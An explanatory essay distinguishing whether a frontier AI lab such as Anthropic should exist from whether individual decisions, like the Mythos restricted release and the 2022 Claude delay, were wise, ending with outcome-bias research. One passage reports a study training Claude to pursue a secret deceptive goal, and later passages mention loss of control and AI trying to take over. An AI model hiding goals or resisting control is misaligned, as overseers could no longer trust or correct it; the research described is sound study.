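# Judging whether an AI lab should exist and judging its individual decisions

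## The two questions people ask about an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. Examples include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. People who argue about these labs ask two different questions, often together. One is whether the lab should exist at all, and the other is whether a particular decision it made, such as delaying a product or backing a law, was a good one.

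A decision Anthropic made in the spring of 2026 shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited set of organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to a new model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic did not yet release the model to the public. In the system card, the technical report that a lab publishes alongside a model, it attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, went further and called all the alternatives "vastly worse". Yet in the same post he warned that "we are headed into existential danger"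 and dismissed the familiar argument that the work must go on because somebody else will otherwise do it.

Mowshowitz did not conclude that Anthropic should not exist, but someone who does think so could still agree with his praise for its decision on 7 April, because he was happy with the outcome "given the capabilities involved exist". Once a company has a model that can break into every major operating system and web browser, keeping it from the public for a while may well be the best thing to do. Whether anyone should have built the model, or the company that built it, is a separate question.

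An *existence verdict* is a judgement on whether the world is better or worse with the lab in it. A *decision verdict* is a judgement on one choice, compared with the other choices the lab had at the time. Both need a *baseline*, which is the situation used for comparison. For the April decision, the baseline is some other course open to Anthropic that month. It could have released the model to everyone at once. It could also have released a version that refused most security work, as Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged. For the existence verdict, the baseline is a world in which the founders never started the company and other people might have built something like Mythos sooner, later or not at all.

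The same fact can count for or against a lab, depending on the baseline. Project Glasswing kept a dangerous tool away from a great many people compared with a general release, but compared with a world without the model, it left one private company able, in Mowshowitz's words, "to hack into basically anything". These descriptions are compatible, and people who argue as if they conflict are usually answering different questions.

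### Why the builders talk about catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a vast scale. The heads of the leading AI labs publicly warn that their own products pose this risk, which is odd for an industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told US senators in July 2023 that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025, according to a 2024 TIME profile of him. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had given similar warnings.

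Part of the worry comes from how engineers make these systems. They feed huge amounts of data into a neural network, a kind of pattern-matching program, rather than writing out the rules it follows. With enough data and computing power, the network learns to write, calculate and draw connections, but nobody knows exactly how. "We grow them," said Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the models' inner workings, when TIME asked why people understand them so poorly.

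That leaves researchers to judge a model largely by its behaviour, which can be misleading. In 2023 a Vox reporter sat in on a meeting at Anthropic where the researcher Evan Hubinger described a plan to train a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal, then see whether standard training would remove the deceit. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, thought it might, since lying could be inefficient for the model. Hubinger saw that if the deceit disappeared, the team could not be sure it had tried hard enough to produce it.

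Amodei was still naming such dangers in November 2026, in a message marking Anthropic's stock market debut. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he mentioned misuse of AI, economic disruption, and loss of control over increasingly powerful systems. Misuse and loss of control count as catastrophic risks when the scale is large enough. The fear about Mythos was that people would misuse its skill at finding software flaws to carry out attacks.

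### How Anthropic came to exist

Amodei trained as a physicist and joined OpenAI in 2016, where he rose to vice president for research. He helped discover the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve with more data and computing power, even without new algorithms. According to TIME, he came to fear that this way of improving AI, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety. In 2020, soon after OpenAI signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, he and several colleagues began to discuss leaving. He and six other senior staff resigned late that year and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more people from OpenAI soon joined them.

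Most of what is known about why the founders left OpenAI comes from the founders themselves. They told Vox that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, and OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei told TIME that leaving came down to "trust, and having the same values". He would not say whether he had distrusted the people he left behind, but one person who had spoken with him at the time said that he had distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A principled disagreement about safety and a personal loss of confidence can easily go together, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

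The founders next needed a reason for people so worried about the technology to build more of it. The *founding premise* is Anthropic's claim that, since powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei described AI to TIME as a technology of simple components and added that "anyone can build it if they have enough money"; on that view, one group's abstaining would not stop it from being built. Kaplan explained why they should build AI rather than watch and criticise. Safety research, he told Vox, is "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models", and almost the only places that can make such models are well-funded companies.

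By the time of the stock market listing, Amodei was putting the matter more gently. In the message that Hindustan Times reported, he wrote that Anthropic rested on the belief that the most powerful technology of the age "should be built for the benefit of humankind". Few of the company's opponents would dispute that belief, but they object to the word "anyway" in the founding premise.

Critics also remember an implicit bargain that the stated premise leaves out. The LessWrong essay *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* describes Anthropic as conveying, in early fundraising and interviews, that it would stay near the frontier to understand the risks but would not lead it. This is a critic's reconstruction of "something like" what the founders conveyed, not a published promise. The essay argues that commercial incentives have weakened the bargain but that it is "still load-bearing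 for how the company justifies its own existence".

The other half of the justification is what Amodei calls the *race to the top*, which means raising the whole industry's safety standards by example from the frontier. The idea is that a competitive lab voluntarily adopts a safety commitment, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, and lawmakers eventually make the common practice binding. Anthropic's main tool for this is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. TIME noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies, though the order of events doesn't show how much Anthropic's example influenced them. Amodei said the aim was a direction "where everyone can be the good guy", and denied that the strategy divides the industry into good and bad companies.

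### Why the two questions run together

For most companies, the two questions are easy to keep separate. Someone can think a car maker botched a recall without wondering whether the world would be better off without the company, because people want cars however it handles recalls. The case for Anthropic depends on how it behaves. Its founding premise justifies its place at the frontier only if it behaves better there than the developers who would otherwise hold that place, and the race to the top requires it to set an example worth copying. Both arguments amount to a prediction about how Anthropic will make decisions, and people naturally check predictions against events. So observers ask whether each decision was wise and also treat it as a test of whether the company should exist.

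Before most people had heard of Anthropic, some were already drawing conclusions about the company from a single decision. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and gained the fame and investment. Amodei thought the delay had probably been right, but told TIME that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". Many people in the AI safety community went beyond judging the decision. They took it as a sign that Anthropic would put safety above money, and gave Amodei's warnings more credit as a result.

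Four years later, people judged the Mythos delay in the same way, but from the opposite direction. About two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, judged it reasonable to offer the full model to a few and the safeguarded version to everyone else. It also reported that some observers suspected the talk of danger was meant to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. The psychologist Gary Marcus clearly shared this suspicion in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noted that the company's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and mocked how quickly a model supposedly too dangerous to release had gone on sale.

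A single sentence can serve as evidence for either side. Anthropic stated in the system card that the RSP had not required it to withhold Mythos. In *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*, this was a sign of how far the company had weakened its policy. A reader who replied underneath took it to mean only that the danger lay in specific threats, not in a general intelligence that had grown too powerful. Neither interpretation addresses whether it was better to withhold the model than to release it. The reader separately supported the restricted release.

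Anthropic's founders knew that they were asking for trust, and they tried to use the company's legal structure to make its future conduct somewhat more predictable. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against returns to investors. The founders also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan that Anthropic described to Vox in 2023, the trust would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. TIME raised concerns that power still lay with a small group that answered to no one outside, and that it was unclear whether the public could sue directors who neglected safety. Outsiders who cannot vote on what a lab does, and have little hope of challenging it in court, must judge it mostly by its decisions, which is another reason they read a great deal into each one.

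### Where things stand in December 2026

Anthropic, a startup of about 50 people when it held back the first Claude, is now among the most valuable companies in the world. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives its revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

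Amodei made more predictions that day about how Anthropic would behave. In a message reported by Hindustan Times, he wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would not give in to business or political pressure. Before the opening bell, Moran reports, he said the goal was to improve the whole industry whether or not Anthropic was ahead, which is the idea of the race to the top. In September he had urged the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

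Many people no longer believe the predictions. In February the company dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short, Mint reported. On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has more than 1,000 signatories. They attack Anthropic's conduct and what they think are its aims, but they do not ask it to close.

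A lawsuit filed on 12 November is closer to the question of whether a lab should exist. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies do not understand their systems or know how to control them, and they want a court to stop what they call an "unlawful path to disaster". The Center is not a neutral source, since it organised the statement against Anthropic a few days later. If it describes the suit correctly, the plaintiffs object to building the models at all, so a better release date would not satisfy them. They also make no exception for Anthropic, which promised to build its models more carefully than the others.

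## What it means to ask whether a lab should exist

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit would presumably say that Anthropic should not exist, at least in its present form. It is harder to guess what the people who signed the statement against the company a few days later would say. Mint reported that they include both supporters of faster AI progress and people who want to slow it down. They agree that Anthropic has behaved badly, but they could easily disagree about whether it should exist.

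The question of whether a lab should exist has several meanings. Someone who asks may want to know what the law should allow, whether the lab's seven founders made a good choice in 2021, how the company has affected the world since then, what it should do next, or whether to apply for a job there. Each of these questions compares the lab with something different.

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
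| Would a well-coordinated world permit such a company? | A world whose governments can agree on limits and enforce them on every developer |
| Was founding it a good choice, given the evidence in 2021? | The other things the founders could have done at the time |
| Is the world better for its having existed so far? | The *no-lab world*: the world as it would be if nobody had founded the lab |
| Should it now continue, leave the frontier or close? | The other courses open to the company today |
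| Should a given person work for it or fund it? | The best other use of that person's time or money |

Strictly speaking, a verdict on whether a lab should exist answers the question about its record so far. The other questions are closely related, but answering one rarely settles another, partly because they concern different times. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a worldwide pause in AI development very unlikely and prepared for a race instead. After ChatGPT alerted the public to AI, they came to think a pause was more likely. Someone who founded a lab in 2021 on the older view may have made a reasonable choice that would be a poor one now. Someone could also think that a company should never have started but that closing it today would be foolish.

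### How one person can answer them differently

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead its research into what is at stake in advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. He explained his reasons in a post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and his answers to the questions in the table differ sharply.

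He is as strict as many of Anthropic's opponents about what a better world would permit. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits justify the risk while people know so little about how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his view, the only viable excuse is that someone else will build it instead. He therefore thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would stop every company now trying to build it, including Anthropic.

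In the world as it is, though, Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good "in expectation", meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. A frontier lab can do some things that outsiders cannot do as well, or at all, such as testing safety methods on the newest models and publishing the results, demonstrating alarming behaviour in models, and telling governments what is happening. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

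Carlsmith also gives reasons to distrust that feeling. If Anthropic didn't exist, the people who work there would be doing something else, and some of it might be valuable. Anthropic may also have weakened the rest of the field by drawing so many safety researchers into one company. He is wary of any hopeful story that depends on the company accepting crippling commercial losses, and he ends up less sure than he would like to be. His estimate also combines what Anthropic has already done with what it may do in future, and someone could easily think well of its record but not of its prospects.

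Carlsmith does not conclude from his view of a wiser world that Anthropic should shut down on its own. A fairly sophisticated argument that it should starts from the fact that the race between labs resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. Some decision theorists hold that in such cases a person should follow the policy they would want everyone who reasons similarly to follow, which here would mean stopping. Carlsmith replies that this works only if the other participants' choices are suitably linked to one's own. Some of Anthropic's rivals openly intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so even if Anthropic reasoned its way to stopping, they would not stop.

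Alexander reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He wants a worldwide pause, preferably lasting decades, but opposes the idea that every safety-minded lab must stop at once and its employees must resign. He thinks this would give up the best fallback plan for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or none at all. Carlsmith accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and devote itself to advocacy and published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

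Carlsmith's decision to work at Anthropic also doesn't depend on the company being good for the world. He reasons that, by default, a new employee strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can push the other way, and he thinks some people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. A reader objected that Carlsmith had overlooked the possibility of working against the company, perhaps by lobbying for an international treaty. This is a good objection, because a career choice should be compared with the best other use of a person's time, and for someone with Carlsmith's abilities that might well be opposing the company.

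Carlsmith's favourable view of Anthropic also carries somewhat less weight because he was about to join the company. In the comments on his post, he said he planned to accept shares for the time being, despite the conflict of interest. His harsher judgements went against that interest, which makes them more persuasive.

Other people give different combinations of answers. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, judges jobs there role by role. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he writes that he has recommended safety jobs at the company to several friends but would hesitate to recommend a team that only makes the models more capable. The company's overall effect mattered more to Shaya Zarkesh. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he resigned in 2026 partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with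 Anthropic in it.

Funding raises the same issues as employment. One of Anthropic's first investors has argued that the founders would have raised as much money without him, so declining would have changed little, and that he could spend his profits on AI safety. Another person declined to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and partly for fear of becoming biased in its favour. A member of the public who invests has even less effect on the company. Buyers in the November share sale helped Anthropic raise money, but anyone who now buys its shares on the Nasdaq pays another investor and affects the company only through the share price.

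### The argument for existence

The founding premise is the start of a longer argument for Anthropic's existence, which has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI anyway.
2. This lab will behave better than the developers whose place it takes.
3. Influence over the industry and useful safety research both require a place at the frontier.
4. The good the lab does there exceeds the harm of speeding up the race.

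If all of these are true, the world is better with the lab in it. The argument assumes that governments have failed to restrain everyone, so it gives no reason to think that a well-coordinated world would permit the lab. Carlsmith can therefore accept nearly the whole argument and still think that no such company should be allowed.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

Amodei restated the premise in his second essay on slowing the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes him describing a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", in which it matters enormously how they build it. Few people would deny that several companies can build powerful AI today.

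The strongest objection is that the people who said in 2021 that powerful AI was coming anyway may have done a good deal to bring it about. In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao says Amodei insisted on training the language model GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. Google's leaders would not commit to one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and Hao reports that Chinese investors also held back until then.

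The founders' defenders can reply that all this happened before Anthropic existed. By the time the founders left, OpenAI had published GPT-3 and secured Microsoft's money, so there was a determined builder even without Anthropic. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how soon others would build the technology. One participant in the debate guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most powerful systems might arrive five to ten years later. That is only a guess, and it concerns three labs stopping together, but even a much shorter delay could matter to people trying to write laws or solve safety problems. The argument that the technology will be built anyway therefore requires that others would build it nearly as soon, not just eventually.

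Whether dangerous AI is inevitable also depends partly on what the labs do. Governments could agree to stop everyone, and a large AI company can make such an agreement more or less likely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who has long warned about superintelligence, writes that he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. He is sure, however, that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. If a lab justifies its work by saying the technology is inevitable but resists limits on the whole industry, it makes that claim more likely to be true.

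### Will this lab behave better?

Some of the best evidence for this premise comes from a critic. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These concessions are stronger evidence than the same claims from Anthropic itself, because the writer has no wish to flatter the company.

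The objection is that good behaviour that requires fairly little sacrifice does not show what a lab will do when it has a great deal to lose. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic promised early on to sound the alarm if safety proved very hard, but never spelled out how it would decide to stop making its models more powerful. It also argues that the company's board and trust are too weak and too close to investors to force that decision. The Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), quotes the signatories' complaint that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". According to Mint, the company told investors in its stock market filing about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help to build the next.

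Defenders can reply that the premise is comparative. It requires only that Anthropic be safer than the developers whose place it takes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Showing that Anthropic is insufficient therefore does not by itself show that the premise is false.

It remains unclear which company, if any, Anthropic displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and 30 per cent if a certain rival does. If Anthropic's work replaces the rival's, the risk falls by half. If both companies go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or just over 40 per cent. Anthropic would then have made the world more dangerous than if the rival had acted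 alone, even though it is as careful as its supporters say.

Anthropic's case lies somewhere between replacing a rival and adding one. Some of the billions that Amazon has put into Anthropic might otherwise have gone to a company with no interest in safety, and some of Anthropic's researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI. Other money and talent might never have gone into building AI. The arithmetic also leaves out the influence that a careful lab could gain by being first, both on how people use the technology and on how governments regulate it.

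### Does it have to be at the frontier?

Kaplan wanted a place there because of the need to experiment on frontier models. Others think the main benefit is political. CA23 lists several arguments for Anthropic's strategy, including that commercial success is useful for influencing policy. Officials have reason to listen to a company that sells the technology they are trying to regulate.

Neither benefit clearly requires the lab to be in the lead. As Mowshowitz points out, Amodei concedes in his essay that Anthropic could run a race to the top from second place or joint first. As an example of how the race works, Amodei says that when a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. For this to work, Anthropic has to be an employer that talented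 people want to join, but it doesn't need the most powerful model in the world.

The case for leading rests on a plan Alexander describes for a world where a worldwide pause is impossible. A safety-minded company, or several together, would get as far ahead of less careful rivals as it could. Just before reaching superintelligence, it would stop and spend its whole lead, say six months, on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A company with no lead would have no time for the research. The leading company would have very advanced AI to help with the work, and would release the result at the last moment before its rivals caught up. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped.

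CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause. If that is right, the company will have pushed the frontier forward for a pause too short to achieve much. The more modest premise that useful research needs models close to the best available is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify trying to overtake everyone else.

Even staying close to the leading labs is expensive. An investor pitch that leaked in 2023 described a planned model ten times more capable than the best models at the time and estimated that it would cost $1 billion over 18 months. A lab that needs that much money has to persuade investors that it will sell something, and it has to compete with other labs to sell it.

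### Do the gains exceed the harm?

A lab that speeds up the AI race leaves less time for safety research and for governments to respond. Part of this harm comes from the lab's presence effect, the change in risk from adding another competitor that behaves like a typical rival, and the rest comes from the lab's own choices.

The most sweeping objection to Anthropic is that its founders accelerated AI so much that nothing they do later can make up for it. A critic argued this at length in 2025. In the critic's view, the founders were moderate accelerationists, people who speed up AI while believing that they are making it safer. Amodei, Kaplan and two other future founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors how to make models more capable. GPT-3 followed within months and, according to Hao, led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. The founders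 then started their own company, which competed on capability. The critic thought that scaling up GPT and starting the company had each shortened the time available for safety by more than any later good could make up for.

Much of this history cannot count against Anthropic's existence. The founders published the scaling laws and built GPT-3 before they started the company, so the harm from that work would have happened without Anthropic. But the history was already available in 2021 as evidence of how the founders weighed speed against caution, so it should inform judgments of the decision to found Anthropic and of the prediction that it would behave better than its rivals.

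The record on acceleration since 2021 is mixed. Anthropic held back the first Claude, and OpenAI set off the boom with ChatGPT. But in July 2023 Anthropic released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit, and in October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's web browser. The critic accepted that none of the company's releases up to then had been a major advance on the state of the art. Since then the company has grown enormously, and according to Mint, Claude was responsible for more than 90 per cent of its code contributions by September 2026. The case that Anthropic itself is speeding up AI development is therefore stronger now than when the critic made it.

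Saying that nothing could make up for the harm is still a claim about the harm's size, which nobody has measured. The critic openly said that the essay was not a balanced analysis. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not address the claims one by one.

Some defenders deny that slower progress would have been safer, because it could have created a "hardware overhang". If researchers had held back while chip makers went on making faster chips, someone could later have used all that computing power at once and made a sudden leap, leaving society no time to adapt. The critic replied that AI companies' demand for chips drives chip makers to produce more. Others argue that when worried people stay away from the labs, they mainly leave the work to people who worry less,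 and slow progress only a little. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this side. He thinks parts of the AI safety community used to be too wary of safety work that might also speed up AI, though he sees arguments both ways.

### Welcoming a competitor for its own sake

An OpenAI employee has given a different reason to be glad that Anthropic exists, which is that control over AI should not be centralised. The employee wants OpenAI to succeed but not to become a monopoly, and thinks that competition produces a variety of ideas and some cooperation between companies on safety. This reason could hold even if Anthropic behaved no better than OpenAI, because the aim is to keep either company from controlling the technology alone.

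That is also the weakness of the argument, since it would justify almost any new competitor, including a reckless one. The employee acknowledged that competition can tempt companies to cut corners. A reader replied that the real disagreement was probably over how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance is small may reasonably care most about monopoly, while someone who thinks it is large will see another competitor as another way for catastrophe to happen. Policies that reduce one risk can also increase the other. Carlsmith supports worldwide limits on superintelligence but accepts that they could make extreme concentrations of power more likely.

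### Founding and closing are decisions too

Founding a company and closing one are both decisions, so each can receive its own decision verdict. Instead of founding Anthropic, the seven founders could have stayed at OpenAI to argue their case, joined a university or campaigned for regulation. A verdict on their choice would depend on what they knew or could have found out at the time. Hao's account suggests they felt hurried because they expected the cost of training frontier models to rise so fast that they would soon be unable to build a competitor.

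Judging whether a lab should exist has a wider scope than judging one of its decisions. It takes in everything that followed the founding, whether or not anyone chose or foresaw it, including ChatGPT's success and the money Anthropic would need to keep up. The comparison is with a world where the lab was never founded, including how other people would have responded to its absence. Because changing circumstances can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a rash one turn out well, anyone who blames the founders for the state of the race in 2026 has to show both that Anthropic made it worse and that the founders could have foreseen this.

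Closing Anthropic now would not produce the no-lab world either. Its published research would stay published, and its staff, customers and computing power would probably go to other companies, some of them less careful. So someone could think founding Anthropic was a disaster and still oppose closing it. Closing it might also do some good that would have been impossible if Anthropic had never existed. If one of the most valuable companies in the world shut down because it feared that its product might kill everyone, politicians and employees at other labs would find the danger harder to dismiss. But opponents of a unilateral shutdown expect the other labs to carry on.

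This uncertainty was central to Holden Karnofsky's answer when an interviewer asked how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic should stop. Speaking for himself rather than for the company, he rejected a fixed threshold. If there were a strong case that the AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If it could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. In between, the decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and keep racing. A reader quoted his answer in the comments on Carlsmith's post.

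Amodei might not be free to make that decision. Another reader asked Carlsmith whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. One reply was that the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors was an obstacle, though a large enough majority of voting shareholders could perhaps change that power first. This exchange took place a year before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

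## Judging one decision: delaying a release

Judging one decision, such as delaying a release, takes less guesswork than judging whether the lab should exist, because the lab exists whichever option it picks. The assessor still has to imagine a different choice and its consequences, but not a world without the lab.

A verdict on a decision depends on who made it, when they made it, what options they had and what they knew at the time, and which rejected option was best. "Anthropic delayed its model" is too vague to judge, but we can judge whether Anthropic's leaders were right to keep Claude private rather than sell it in the late summer of 2022, given what they then knew about their rivals.

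Where the concern is catastrophic risk, the verdict comes down to a subtraction:

value of the decision = E[risk | best alternative, K] − E[risk | choice made, K]

E[risk] is the expected risk, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Both terms in the subtraction are conditional on K, which consists of the lab's existence and what it knew at the time. The best alternative is the rejected option with the lowest expected risk. If the choice carried a 2.0 per cent chance of catastrophe and the best alternative 2.3 per cent, the decision's value is 0.3 percentage points. A negative value means that the lab rejected a safer option.

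The comparison has to be with the best alternative, because almost any decision looks good beside a reckless one. Default conduct, which is what a typical rival would have done in the lab's position, is also the wrong comparison. A lab can behave better than its rivals and still miss a safer option it had. The formula leaves out a product's ordinary benefits, such as the work customers could have done with it during a delay. Anyone who also cares about those benefits has to decide how much extra risk they are worth.

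An assessor can work through a decision in six steps:

1. Name the people who made the decision and the last date on which they could have chosen differently. This may be weeks before the public heard about it.
2. List the options open on that date, including any the lab never mentioned, and cross out those it could not have carried out.
3. Set out what the lab knew, and what it could have found out at a reasonable cost.
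4. Estimate the risk under each option, allowing for how rivals, customers and governments would probably have responded.
5. Do the subtraction, then change the shakiest estimates and see whether the answer changes sign.
6. Look at what happened afterwards, and use it only to check whether the estimates were reasonable when the lab made its choice.

Nobody has measured the risks in the fourth step, so any numbers there are rough guesses. They are still useful for showing which guess a disagreement depends on.

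### Holding back the first Claude

Even the start date of the 2022 delay is uncertain. TIME reported that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer, but Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts the training of the first version in the spring. The two accounts may refer to different stages. If a usable model existed by May, Anthropic kept it private for about six months, rather than three, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November. A company also has to decide repeatedly whether to continue a delay. Waiting could have been right in June and wrong in October if Anthropic had learned in between that a rival was about to launch.

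The accounts give slightly different reasons too. According to TIME, Amodei feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public deployment and had tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These reasons are compatible, because if the danger lay in showing everyone what was possible, much of the reason for waiting disappeared when another company showed them. But one reader who replied to a forum post about the statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took it to mean that Claude was still somewhat ahead, and worried about speeding up the race.

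Most people compare the delay with a public launch that summer. Anthropic could also have sold Claude quietly to a few businesses, which would have brought in some money without showing the public what it could do. That was arguably the better alternative, but a public launch is the simpler comparison, and the 2022 argument was mainly about that.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in the summer of 2022 Anthropic thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a rival would launch a similar product in 3 months and a 50 per cent chance that it would take 24 months. Waiting would then postpone a public race by (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 24) = 13.5 months in expectation. Waiting actually postponed the race by about 3 months. Suppose also that each month of postponement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points by giving researchers and governments more time, and that by waiting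 Anthropic loses money and influence that would have lowered that chance by 0.05 points.

| Invented case | Race postponed by | Risk avoided | Risk added by lost influence | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival launches in 3 months | 3 months | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Rival launches in 24 months | 24 months | 0.24 | 0.05 | +0.19 |
| Expected value in summer 2022 | 13.5 months | 0.135 | 0.05 | +0.085 |

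On these numbers, waiting was a good decision that turned out badly. It would have been a bad decision only if Anthropic should have been more than about 90 per cent sure that a rival would launch within three months, because the expected postponement would then fall below five months. The example also assumes that launching Claude would certainly have started a race, but Anthropic was then small and little known, and the public might have paid little attention. If the chance of starting a race was only one in two, the expected postponement halves to 6.75 months and waiting is barely worthwhile.

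A more basic objection is that postponing the race might not have made anyone safer. TIME observed that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the possibility of catastrophe. If the public had become alarmed a few months earlier, laws might also have come sooner. Someone who thinks governments act only after a shock could put the value of each month's delay at zero or less, and so conclude that Anthropic should have launched.

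In 2024, Amodei was still not sure that waiting had been right. TIME called his uncertainty understandable because a race began anyway and the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. He could largely have foreseen the cost, since he knew that a release could bring the company fame and fortune. But he could not have known in the summer of 2022 that the race would begin that November, so the race is a poor reason to doubt the choice he made then.

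### Why the result affects the judgement

Psychologists call this mistake *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in five experiments with university students in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated how good this decision was in a version where the operation succeeded and a version where the man died.

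The students rated the doctor's decision higher when the patient lived. In other experiments, after a good result, students also thought the person who decided was more competent and were more willing to let that person decide for them. The researchers had made clear that the students had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the result gave them no new information about the decision. When asked, students said they should not take outcomes into account, but they took them into account anyway.

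The experiments closest to the case of Claude used gambles for money. Students thought better of a choice when the rejected option would have gone badly, and worse of it when that option would have gone well. People judge Anthropic's delay the same way. ChatGPT's success showed everyone what Anthropic had given up. If no rival had launched a chatbot until 2024, people would probably credit Anthropic with great foresight for the same delay.

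Later work supports the finding. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with nearly 700 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was stronger than in the original and appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count. In *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), Brownback and Kuhn had people judge how hard others had worked. The judges could see the exact effort, but luck still influenced their ratings.

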